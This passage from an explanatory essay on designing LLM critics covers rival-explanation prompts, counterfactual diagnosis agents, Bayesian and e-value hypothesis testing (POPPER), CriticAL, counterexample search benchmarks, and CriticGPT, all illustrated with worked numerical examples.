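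Chen and colleagues' own system, ECR-Agent, did better. One step lists five candidate diagnoses, while another summarises the findings without reference to them. The system then looks up evidence that would separate the candidates and lists what else should be present if each were true. With the same Qwen model, this raised accuracy on the original cases to 55% and the share of pairs with both answers right from 12% to 20%. A version that also learned from 853 solved cases reached 69% and 24%.

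Some of the gain may come from the medical databases the system consults. Its isolation is only partial, because the final step receives the initial intuition along with the evidence. The critic in ECR-Agent works only on the training cases, where it knows the right answer, so the results support comparing predictions but not using a separate critic.

ECR-Agent reached the right answer for the young smoker, but its evidence table contains errors. The table lists an earlier clot in a vein as evidence that rules out a collapsed lung, but such a clot doesn't rule one out. It also lists a personal history in favor of a collapsed lung, though the altered case no longer contains that history. Even a tidy table can have wrong entries, so someone has to check the ones that decide the answer.

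### Changing the findings

Another way to find out which findings matter is to change them and see whether the diagnosis changes. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call this counterfactual case editing. The system first lists three possible diagnoses. Agents playing specialists then edit the findings behind each one, for example by changing "fever" to "no fever" or severe pain to mild discomfort, and diagnose the edited case. The size of the effect is the counterfactual probability gap:

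gap = |p(first diagnosis, original case) − p(new diagnosis, edited case)|

The specialists discuss the edits with the largest effects. If fewer than three quarters of them agree after several rounds, a judge decides.

The method had the highest average accuracy for all seven models that You, Chen and colleagues tested. Its gains over ordinary step-by-step prompting ranged from about 2 percentage points for one small medical model to 13 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a trial on 30 cases, removing the editing step cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, the largest drop from removing any component. That is a difference of six cases, so the effect's size is very uncertain.

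If an edit turns 90% confidence in one disease into 90% confidence in another, the gap is zero even though the finding was decisive. The system's ranking of edits accounts for a change of diagnosis, but the specialists still see the raw gap. In the paper's main example, one specialist saw an edit change the diagnosis but dismissed the evidence because the gap was small. A critic using this method should report the new diagnosis along with the probability.

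Another, more basic limit is that editing shows only which findings the model relies on, and a model with a mistaken belief about a disease will rely on the wrong ones. The technique is best at exposing a conclusion that doesn't depend on the evidence cited for it. For example, if the crash report would still name the driver as the cause after someone deleted the driver's installation dates, its conclusion didn't depend on those dates.

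The specialists are not isolated, because they see each other's reports and arguments. The judge must choose from the original three diagnoses, so it can never select a disease missing from that list.

### Devil's advocates in panels

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) later tested a version of Ke and colleagues' devil's advocate on a larger scale, as a baseline on 2,000 hospital notes. For each note, the system had to pick the correct diagnoses from 6 to 12 candidates. The next table gives the F1 score, followed by the percentage of notes with exactly the right set of diagnoses.

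| Model | One call | Devil's advocate | Majority vote of identical agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 / 44% | 83.1 / 57% | 85.8 / 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 / 50% | 85.6 / 66% | 78.2 / 58% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 / 60% | 75.6 / 47% | 74.0 / 59% |

The advocate helped two models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it left F1 unchanged and reduced the share of fully correct notes by 13 percentage points. On Llama, a plain vote did better than the advocate while using a third of the tokens. None of these results comes close to the jump from 0 to 71.3%, probably in large part because the baseline here was fair.

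This advocate was closer to isolated than the others. Its printed prompt contains the note and the proposed diagnoses but none of the reasoning behind them. The prompt asks it to find faults by challenging each diagnosis and voting to keep or remove it. It could remove a wrong diagnosis but had no way to propose a missing one.

Lu, Lin and Zhang's own design is a panel of three specialists, chosen to suit the patient, who judge every candidate independently. The panel beat the advocate on Llama and GPT-OSS and roughly matched it on Gemma. On the much stronger GPT-5.4, the panel raised F1 only slightly, from 90.0 with a single call to 91.3. Lu, Lin and Zhang did not run the advocate on that model.

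An assigned dissenter can also work inside a group. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, found that medical agents often settled on an answer without discussing it, so they added a "Catfish Agent" to challenge early agreement. On difficult exam questions with GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 36% to 50% when the dissenter adjusted its tone to the level of agreement, and to 45% when it did not. The dissenter reads the whole discussion, and much of its value comes from countering agreement without debate, a problem the agents would not have had if they had worked separately.

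In these studies, asking for alternatives or for evidence that distinguishes between explanations often helps, but it helps less when the starting point is strong. None of the studies compares an isolated critic with one that makes the same request inside the conversation, so the case for combining isolation with rival explanations is still an inference from separate results.

### A worked example

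One of Ke and colleagues' cases shows what the critic should produce. A 53-year-old woman has had trouble breathing and a swollen face and neck for three days. She has used henna. She has a history of rectal cancer and still has a port, a device under the skin that delivers drugs through a tube into a large vein near the heart.

Suppose the generator diagnoses anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, caused by the henna. Her doctors thought the same at first. A critic might propose these rivals:

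- **Blocked vena cava.** A clot or tumour obstructs the large vein that drains the head and arms.
- **Contact allergy.** The skin is reacting to the dye, more slowly than in anaphylaxis.
- **Drug-induced angioedema.** A medicine, such as certain blood pressure tablets, is causing deep swelling.

The matrix below is simplified for illustration. The last two rows list things a doctor could check that the case summary doesn't mention.

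| Finding | Anaphylaxis | Blocked vena cava | Contact allergy | Drug-induced angioedema | Does it discriminate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swollen face and neck | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | No |
| Difficulty breathing | Expected | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Against contact allergy |
| Three days of symptoms | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Possible | Yes, against anaphylaxis |
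| Use of henna | Expected | No bearing | Expected | No bearing | Weakly, for the two allergies |
| Port and past cancer | No bearing | Expected | No bearing | No bearing | Yes, for a blocked vein |
| *To check:* enlarged veins on the chest | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Would discriminate |
| *To check:* blockage on a contrast scan | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Would discriminate strongly |

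The most alarming findings, the swelling and the breathing difficulty, do little to distinguish anaphylaxis from a blocked vein. The duration and the port are more useful. She probably has the port because of the cancer, so the two share a row to avoid counting the same clue twice. The matrix also shows that a list of her medicines is missing, which makes angioedema hard to assess.

After discussion, Ke and colleagues' system reached the correct diagnosis, a blocked vena cava, in all five runs. Untreated anaphylaxis can kill within minutes, so a doctor who seriously suspects it treats it while checking the rivals, rather than waiting for the matrix to be complete.

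### A prompt for rival explanations

The blind first call needs only the findings and a request for the five most credible explanations. For the second call, which also receives the generator's claim, a prompt could read:

> Below are some findings and one explanation of them, which may be right or wrong.
>
> List the findings that any explanation has to account for, and any important information that is missing.
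>
> Then give up to five other explanations. Each must involve a different cause, account for the main findings, and be credible enough that a specialist would spend time checking it. Include any that would be dangerous to miss, even if unlikely.
>
> For the original explanation and each rival, state what it predicts that the others do not. If two explanations predict the same things, merge them.
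>
> Make a table of findings against explanations. Mark each cell "expected", "possible", "unlikely" or "no bearing", and point out the rows that distinguish the original from its rivals.
>
> Finish with the easiest check that could show the original explanation is wrong. If you find no credible rival, say so. Do not rewrite the original or comment on its style.

The prompt allows the critic to find no rival explanation because a critic that must always produce one has the same weakness as an assigned devil's advocate. The wording is untested, so a user with past cases should use them to compare it with a shorter prompt.

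### How lists of rivals go wrong

Some rivals restate the claim, as happened in Wason's experiment. For example, a critic might offer "a fault in the database connection layer" as an alternative to "a faulty driver". Other explanations sound alike but differ in substance. In another of Ke and colleagues' cases, the wrong diagnosis was heart inflammation from an immune reaction linked to COVID-19, and the right one was heart inflammation from a bacterial infection, which is treated differently. Comparing their predictions is therefore safer than comparing their wording. If two explanations have identical columns in the matrix, either they are the same for present purposes or the user needs another test to separate them.

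Vague rivals, such as "an infection" or "a configuration problem", cause similar trouble because they predict so little that they fit almost any finding. Ke and colleagues' graders marked such answers wrong. A user who gets one can ask the critic for a specific cause.

Other rivals are specific but implausible. A critic told to produce five explanations may find two good ones and fill the list with unlikely ones, such as cosmic rays or sabotage. These take time to reject, and rejecting them can make the original claim look stronger than it is. Asking the critic for a rough probability for each rival helps, but a strict cut-off would be a mistake. In the medical cases, the right answer was often the less typical one, and the models erred by sticking to the familiar diagnosis. An unlikely rival should stay on the list if it is easy to check or if missing it would be dangerous.

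The most serious failure is leaving the right explanation off the list, because testing the listed explanations can't recover it. Running the same prompt again doesn't reliably fix this. In Ke and colleagues' preprint, the top two diagnoses included the right one in all five runs for 12 of the 16 cases, in four runs for one case, and in none for the other three, which a sixth run would probably have missed too.

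One of those three was a woman with tuberculosis whose doctors had diagnosed heart failure. They learned only later that she was taking a drug that suppresses the immune system. If the agents also lacked that fact, they needed a better question about her medicines. This is why the prompt has the critic identify missing information before proposing rivals.

Lu, Lin and Zhang also tried drawing ten answers from one prompt and taking the majority. On Llama, this raised F1 by only 0.2 points while using ten times the tokens. But they ran every model at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the result is weak evidence about how well more varied sampling would work.

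Giving separate calls different starting points is more promising. On a subset of 200 notes, going from one specialist to three raised F1 from 64.8 to 69.0, and adding up to four more brought no further gain. For the server crashes, one call could look for hardware causes, another for software causes and a third for causes in how people use the system, without seeing each other's lists. The user then merges the lists and adds a final entry, "something not listed here". If every named explanation does badly on the rows that discriminate between them, that entry is the best one left, and the critic needs to go back to the data for more candidates.

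## Testing the rival explanations against evidence

To find out which explanation is right, the critic should choose a test whose result is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. Its matrix of explanations and findings shows where to look for such a test, because it shows where the explanations predict different results.

### A 12% rise in sales

Suppose an online shop introduces a new checkout page and its sales rise by 12% over the next month. The generator's report attributes the rise to the page. The critic proposes two rival explanations: sales usually rise at this time of year, or a change to the tracking software means that the shop now counts orders it used to miss. From the information it has so far, the critic assigns a probability of 0.60 to the page, 0.25 to the season and 0.15 to the tracking change. These are the priors, the probabilities before the test.

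The shop could wait to see whether sales stay up for another week. Or it could look at a neighbouring country where it still uses the old page, and see whether sales rose as much there. For each result, the critic estimates a likelihood, which is the probability of that result if a given explanation is true. The new probabilities then follow from Bayes' rule:

p(explanation after the result) = prior × likelihood / sum of (prior × likelihood) over all the explanations

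| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of "sales stayed up another week" | New probability | Likelihood of "the unchanged page rose as much" | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New page | 60% | 0.90 | 62% | 0.05 | 12% |
| Season | 25% | 0.80 | 23% | 0.70 | 70% |
| Tracking change | 15% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.30 | 18% |

For the page, the comparison with the other country gives 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Dividing this by the total, 0.03 + 0.175 + 0.045 = 0.25, gives 12%.

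Another good week would raise the probability that the new page caused the rise in sales only from 60% to 62%, even though it would look like confirmation in a report. The comparison with the other country, which had the old page, makes the season the leading explanation. It was also a fair test of the new page because, by the critic's own figures, there was a 75% chance that sales in the other country would not rise as much, and that result would have raised the new page's probability to 76%.

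The likelihoods are guesses, so it helps to check how changing them affects the result. If the critic had set the page's likelihood at 0.20 instead of 0.05, the page would end at 35% and the season at 51%. The season would still lead, but by too little to act on without another test.

A good next test of the tracking change would be to check the shop's bank receipts, which would not have risen if the shop had only begun counting more orders. Suppose the receipts also rose by 12%, and the likelihood of that rise is 0.95 under the page explanation, 0.95 under the season and 0.05 under the tracking change. The probability of the tracking change then falls from 18% to 1%, while the odds between the page and the season stay the same. Multiplying likelihoods from several tests in this way works only if the tests provide separate evidence, which bank receipts and the payment provider's monthly statement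 would not.

The critic should write down the likelihoods before it sees the result, because afterwards almost any result can seem to be what the favoured explanation predicted. Written predictions also make the comparison easier, as they did in Gogleva and colleagues' gene networks.

Data that suggested an explanation can't also test it. If the critic proposed a seasonal effect because sales rose in the same month last year, it needs figures from other years to test that explanation. *EvoBelief* (2026), a system in which agents build up tested beliefs about their surroundings, enforces a similar rule. When an agent forms a hypothesis in one episode, only a later, independent occurrence can validate it.

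### POPPER, step by step

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that automates a longer series of tests. POPPER takes a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other) and tries to reject the null hypothesis that no such relationship exists.

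1. **Design.** One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a way to test it. It sees the names and columns of the available tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data (apart from an example row of each table in the printed prompt). It therefore can't choose a test because it knows how the test will come out.
2. **Relevance check.** Another call scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the system discards tests with low scores. If the main null hypothesis is true, the test's own null hypothesis must be true as well. Otherwise a striking result could have nothing to do with the main hypothesis.
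3. **Execution.** A second agent writes and runs Python code on the data. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the test's null hypothesis is true.
4. **Combination.** The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. **Stopping.** The system rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the rate of false positives that the user will tolerate. Otherwise it goes on until it has used up its allowance of tests. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the threshold was 10.

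The system converts p-values to e-values because it decides after each test whether to run another. If it simply stopped as soon as any p-value fell below 0.1, it would find such a value 41% of the time with five independent tests of a false hypothesis.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with $1 and reinvests everything can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. This holds even if the gambler decides after each round whether to continue.

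Huang and colleagues use the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ lies between 0 and 1. Setting κ to 0.5 reproduces the totals in their example and gives:

e = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. A single test reaches 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. Two results at the conventional threshold of 0.05 give a total of 5, and three give 11.2.

The ZAP70 run took four rounds:

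| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Does its activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter its activity also affect the pathway? | none; the test failed | 0.50, if p = 1 | 1.33 |
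| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

The individual e-values and the third total were calculated from the printed p-values and are not in the paper. Huang and colleagues print a final total of 30.78, which matches the calculation, apart from rounding, only if the failed round counts as p = 1. Leaving that round out would give about 61.5. Counting it as p = 1 is a cautious way to treat a test that produced nothing, and the total passes 10 in either case.

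### How often POPPER was right

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by randomly shuffling the columns of the data, which destroyed any real relationship. In the table, power is the share of true hypotheses that the system confirmed.

| Hypotheses | False positives | Power | False positives without the relevance checker | Power without it |
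| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published research | 10.3% | 64% | 13.4% | 61% |
| Genes and Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58% | 34.0% | 90% |
| Genes and interferon gamma | 8.5% | 59% | 30.0% | 72% |

The false positive rate stayed near or below the 10% limit. Without the relevance checker, POPPER confirmed many more of the true gene hypotheses, but it also confirmed about a third of the false ones. Counting only correct confirmations would have made the checker look harmful.

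Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on 18 of the tasks and took almost ten times as long, though a real difference in performance could easily go undetected with so few tasks. The choice of model mattered more. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER confirmed 78% of the false hypotheses about Interleukin-2. All of these models are now old, and newer ones should write better tests, but the statistical guarantee still depends on every p-value being valid.

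The most common problem in 128 failed runs was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), for example by ignoring the assumptions behind a test. Tests too weak to be conclusive accounted for 28%, tests that did not follow from the hypothesis for 17%, and faulty code for 9%. Only one run involved invented data. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers checked 30 of them.

One false positive shows the need for an extra check that compares the finished code with the plan. The design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to Interleukin-2. The execution agent tested only whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not make Interleukin-2, so its tiny p-value was for a different question. The relevance checker could not have caught this because it reads the plan before the code is written.

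Another run, on the gene GRAP2, has a less obvious weakness. The first three completed tests gave p-values of 0.031, 0.18 and 0.028, which combine to give an e-value of about 9.9, just under the threshold. But all three used the same table of gene activity by tissue, and the third largely repeated the first with an adjustment. The proof of the 10% limit requires each e-value to be valid given the data already used, and repeated analyses of one table don't meet that condition. The hypothesis about GRAP2 was true, so this didn't cause a false positive here.

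In POPPER's prompt for the final summary, the model is instructed to answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. "Not established" would be accurate, because with a power of about 60%, the system would call roughly four in ten true hypotheses false.

Confirmation is also weaker evidence when most of the hypotheses being tested are false. If 10 out of 100 gene hypotheses were true, POPPER, at its rates for Interleukin-2, would confirm about 6 of those 10 and about 7 of the 90 false ones, so more than half of its confirmations would be wrong. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every hypothesis is false and so every confirmation is wrong, whatever the error rate.

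### What rejecting "no relationship" leaves open

POPPER tests the claim that there is no relationship, not the hypothesis it receives, and a rival explanation may predict the same relationship. In the shop example, a test of "sales did not change when the page changed" would give a tiny p-value, but the season and the tracking change would explain that result just as well as the page change.

The ZAP70 run has the same gap. T cells, a type of immune cell, use both ZAP70 and Interleukin-2, so a tissue with more T cells will show more activity from both genes even if neither affects the other. This explanation also predicts the correlation in the second round, and a smaller p-value would not count against it.

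The remedy is to make the rival explanation the null hypothesis. The critic would test whether ZAP70 and Interleukin-2 are still related among samples with the same share of T cells. In the shop example, the null hypothesis would be that sales rose just as much where the old page stayed. The third GRAP2 test came close to this by adjusting for a gene that is active in nearly every cell. That adjustment accounts for tissues that are more active overall, but not for tissues with more T cells. Listing the rival explanations first allows the critic to choose the adjustment each one requires.

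Agents can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, such as whom to include and what to adjust for. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant relationship, with scores rising by 0.005 points for every 10 units (p = 0.855).

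These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060 per 10 units, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from none, so it is not evidence against the first. A critic that reports "I reran the analysis and the effect disappeared" should also report whether the new interval excludes the old estimate.

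The experiment still suggests that giving an agent a result to aim for is risky. It is safer to choose the analysis before anyone runs it, or to run every reasonable version and report how many give the same result.

Fa and Culjak argue more broadly that when an agent runs a program, each failure rules out a wrong version, but when it reanalyses a dataset, it mostly finds more explanations that fit. They therefore want agents to design new experiments that separate explanations, and they criticise POPPER because all of its tests so far analyse existing databases. I think they underrate existing data, which can rule out a rival if that rival predicts a different result, just as the figures from the neighbouring country ruled one out. But existing data can't help if the proposed causes always occur together. If the shop had changed the page everywhere on the same day, it would have to show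 the old page to a random half of its visitors for a few weeks. The season and the tracking change would affect both halves equally, so a lasting difference would point to the page. The critic can propose this experiment, but the shop has to agree to run it.

### When the p-value itself is wrong

Combining p-values correctly doesn't help if the agent used the wrong statistical test. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 425 tasks in which an agent receives a dataset and a scientific question and must choose the test itself. One question was whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher share of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in the data but still fitted a straight line, and it reported a highly significant relationship that those values had produced. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

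The code ran without errors and the agent had mentioned the warning sign, so a critic that only checks whether the analysis runs would have approved it. In POPPER, the bad p-value would have become a large e-value. The critic can guard against this by asking for the test to be repeated with a method that makes different assumptions, and by investigating any disagreement between the two results.

Miao and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on artificial tasks with known answers. It did better than GPT-5.4 (no longer current) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that the larger models' problem is partly a lack of practice. The scoring compares each p-value with that of one reference analysis, so it can penalise a different analysis that a statistician would accept.

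### Turning an objection into a significance test

Critics often object that a statistical model leaves something out, which is nearly always true, but the omission often doesn't matter. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test such objections when the model can generate artificial data, as many statistical models can.

Suppose the generator models the shop's daily sales as random variation around one level before the page changed and another afterwards. The critic suggests that the model wrongly ignores weekends. CriticAL makes the critic write this objection as a short Python function, which here subtracts average weekday sales from average weekend sales. The fitted model then generates, say, 1,000 artificial sales histories, and the function runs on each of these and the real one. If only 3 of the 1,000 show a gap at least as large as the real gap, the p-value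 is 0.003, and the model probably misses something about weekends.

A critic that tries enough functions will find a small p-value by luck. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of functions tried. If the critic tried 24 functions, the p-value for the objection about weekends becomes 0.072, which is no longer below the usual threshold of 0.05.

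In one experiment, Li and colleagues built an artificial dataset about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Radon levels depended on local uranium and on whether they were measured in the basement or on the first floor. The statistical model under review left out the floor, and the dataset included two irrelevant variables with plausible names. Of CriticAL's 20 objections, five passed the significance test, and four of those identified the floor as the missing variable. An ordinary LLM critic gave such general advice that the LLM revising the analysis often added every available variable, including the irrelevant ones.

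When the data came from the model under review, CriticAL's false alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. On real datasets, its objections led to a model that was better by more than two standard errors 82% of the time. Those results came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the method did not need an especially strong LLM.

The LLM in CriticAL sees the model's code and a description of the data, but not the data itself or the model's predictions. This stops it from picking a function that it already knows will give a striking result, but the critic can also miss obvious faults as a result. For example, the model for a dataset about mesquite bushes could predict negative values for quantities that are never negative.

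A significant result shows that the model is wrong in some way, but the error may not affect the conclusion. The shop's model may handle weekends badly and still be right about the 12%. So the critic should add the missing factor, refit the model and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Counterexamples and running the code

To refute the claim "this function sorts any list", the critic needs only one list that the function doesn't sort. Finding that list may be hard, but once the critic has it, anybody can check it by running the function, without having to trust the critic's reasoning.

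The counterexample does have to be genuine. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that looks for inputs on which programs from coding competitions fail. They accept a counterexample only if it meets three conditions:

- The input obeys the rules of the problem. A program that only has to handle lists of up to 1,000 numbers has not failed if it crashes on a million.
- A trusted solution handles the input correctly.
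- The program under review does not.

The agent supplies only the input. Running the trusted solution on that input gives the correct output, so the agent can't invent it. The agent also runs the program during its search instead of only reading it. For example, if it suspects that the program fails on disconnected networks, it tries a network of two unconnected points.

Shi and colleagues also had their agent look for mistakes in the software that judges the counterexamples, by sending it illegal inputs that it should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept. They had these mistakes fixed before the main search began. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.

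Early results for language models were poor. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from recent programming competitions. The strongest model, o3-mini, found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of them, although its competition rating implied it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Giving it the correct solution raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so knowing the right answer was evidently not enough for it to find where a wrong program fails.

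REFUTE was deliberately hard. Half of the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing, and Sinha and colleagues had removed programs that random inputs could easily break. The 9% figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday bugs, and it is also out of date, since it comes from early 2025.

In one of their side experiments, they asked models to write a slow but simple solution, generate random inputs and look for any on which it disagreed with the program being tested. About 35% of all attempts ended with a false counterexample, mostly because the model's simple solution was wrong. A critic runs the same risk, because most projects have no trusted solution to compare with. It can instead compare a new version with the old one, as the reviewer of cattrs did, or check a property that any correct output must have, for example that a sorted list contains the same items as the original.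 If it has to write its own reference solution, someone should work through the disputed case by hand.

Mathematics has stricter checks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained models to find counterexamples and prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their main problem was a shortage of practice material, so they made more by removing conditions from known theorems. For example, the statement "no even number greater than 2 is prime" becomes false without the condition "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample.

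The removed condition is also used to give the model partial credit during training. Any counterexample to the weakened statement must break that condition, or it would contradict the original theorem. If the condition was that a number is greater than 2, for example, a model that proposes a number no greater than 2 gets partial credit even if it can't complete the proof. With partial credit, the trained system solved about 49% of its validation problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% without it.

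Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 practice problems this way. On a separate set of 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, their system solved 222 (21%) at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing model. The true success rate is probably somewhat higher, because a program translated the problems into Lean and some translations were faulty. Lean guarantees only that the proof fits the formal statement, so a critic that uses it must also check that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original claim.

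These were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The strongest systems achieved much more in the same year. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture is a famous problem about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed.

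The two disproofs differ in how easy they are to check. The unit distance conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement can refute it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the Jacobian conjecture counterexample takes very little time to verify, though brute force would almost certainly not have found it. Individual successes don't give a rate to compare with REFUTE's 9%, but they make it implausible that finding counterexamples is still a general weakness of the best models.

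### Claims that only documents can test

Running code can't establish whether a competitor raised its prices in March or why a committee rejected a plan. The same rule applies to such claims, but the critic has to identify which documents would exist if each explanation were true. If the shop changed its tracking software, the change log should have an entry from the week sales rose. If the season is responsible, earlier annual reports should show similar rises.

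Finding nothing is strong evidence against an explanation only if the search would probably have found something had the explanation been true. Suppose the change log contains no entry for the tracking software. If the shop logs nine changes in ten, the probability of finding no entry despite a change is 0.1, and the tracking explanation falls from 15% to about 2%. If the shop logs only one change in five, that probability is 0.8, and the explanation falls only to about 12%. So the critic should report what it found, where it searched and how complete the records are.

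Several documents may also share one origin. Five news articles based on the same press release count as one source, and so do an agent's report and another agent's summary of it. The critic should trace a claim back to the earliest document, then look for another by someone with separate access to the facts. Because models can misread or invent sources, it should also quote the passage it relies on and say where it is, so that a judge can check the objection quickly without repeating the search.

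Even a genuine document may record only what its author believed. If a manager wrote in an email that "the new page is working", the email shows that the manager believed it. The manager may have based that belief on the same 12% figure everyone else saw, so the email may not be independent evidence that the page worked.

### When nothing available separates the explanations

Sometimes every result the critic can obtain is about equally likely under all the explanations. In that case, it should leave the probabilities roughly where they were and say so. A model asked for a verdict may feel obliged to give one, like POPPER's summary with its "False", so the critic's prompt should list "undecided" as an acceptable answer. The report should still tell the user what would settle the matter. For the shop, it could read:

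> The cause is still undecided. The available sales figures fit the new page, the season and the tracking change about equally well, so the estimates remain 60%, 25% and 15%. Comparing recorded orders with bank receipts would test the tracking change and should take about an hour. Showing the old page to a random half of visitors for a few weeks would separate the page's effect from those of the season and the tracking change. For now, the evidence supports the claim that sales rose by 12% after the page changed, but not that the page raised them by 12%.

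The critic should also distinguish tests that gave no clear result from tests it could not run. A test that finds no effect, with a narrow confidence interval, rules out a large effect. If a script crashed or a table was missing, the explanation remains untested, and the user may be able to fix the problem.

Whether the shop should run the missing test depends on what it will do with the answer. The cause of the 12% doesn't affect the decision to keep the new page if the shop would keep it anyway, because customers like it and it costs nothing to run. But if the shop is about to spend a year's budget on rebuilding the page for ten more countries, it would be worth showing some visitors the old page for a few weeks first.

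## Deciding which objections to accept

After testing its rival explanations, the critic produces a list of objections, some of which will be wrong. If most of the output is correct, even a good critic can raise more false alarms than sound objections. Someone therefore has to decide which objections to accept before anyone changes the output.

### When most claims are right

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. The critic objects to 60% of the wrong claims and 15% of the right ones, which gives, on average, 6 correct objections and 13.5 false alarms. Only 31% of its objections are correct, even though it is four times as likely to object to a wrong claim as to a right one, because there are nine times as many right claims.

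A second check can then examine each objection. If it keeps 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, 5.4 sound objections and 1.35 false alarms remain, so 80% of the list is right. In exchange, the check discards an average of 0.6 of a real error that the critic had found. In terms of odds:

odds that an objection is right = (10/90) × (0.60/0.15) × (0.90/0.10) = 4, or 80%

The next table shows the effect on the report, assuming the generator fixes every error it changes and makes every correct claim it changes wrong.

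| What the generator changes | Errors repaired | Right claims spoiled | Wrong claims afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every claim the critic disputes | 6 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Only claims whose objection survives the second check | 5.4 | 1.35 | about 6 |

Assuming that every needless change spoils a claim is pessimistic, since some only add a caveat. But if more than 44% (6/13.5) of the needless changes introduce an error, accepting every objection still leaves the report worse than if it had not been reviewed.

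The share of objections that are right depends heavily on the quality of the draft. If 50 of the 100 claims were wrong, 80% of the same critic's objections would be right without any second check. If only 2 were wrong, about 8% would be right, and the second check would raise this only to 42%. Objections to a polished report therefore need more careful sorting than objections to a rough draft.

The calculation also assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the critic's. If the check runs on the same model and accepts half of the unsound objections, only 44% of the objections it accepts are sound.

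### CriticGPT and its successors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a critic for real work. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. It received a question and an answer and replied with comments attached to quoted passages of the code.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing LLM critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these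 ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though they had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. To check how hard the bugs were to detect, McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect altered code. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

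Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time on natural errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. A person had already caught all of the natural errors, which probably made that comparison easier for the contractors.

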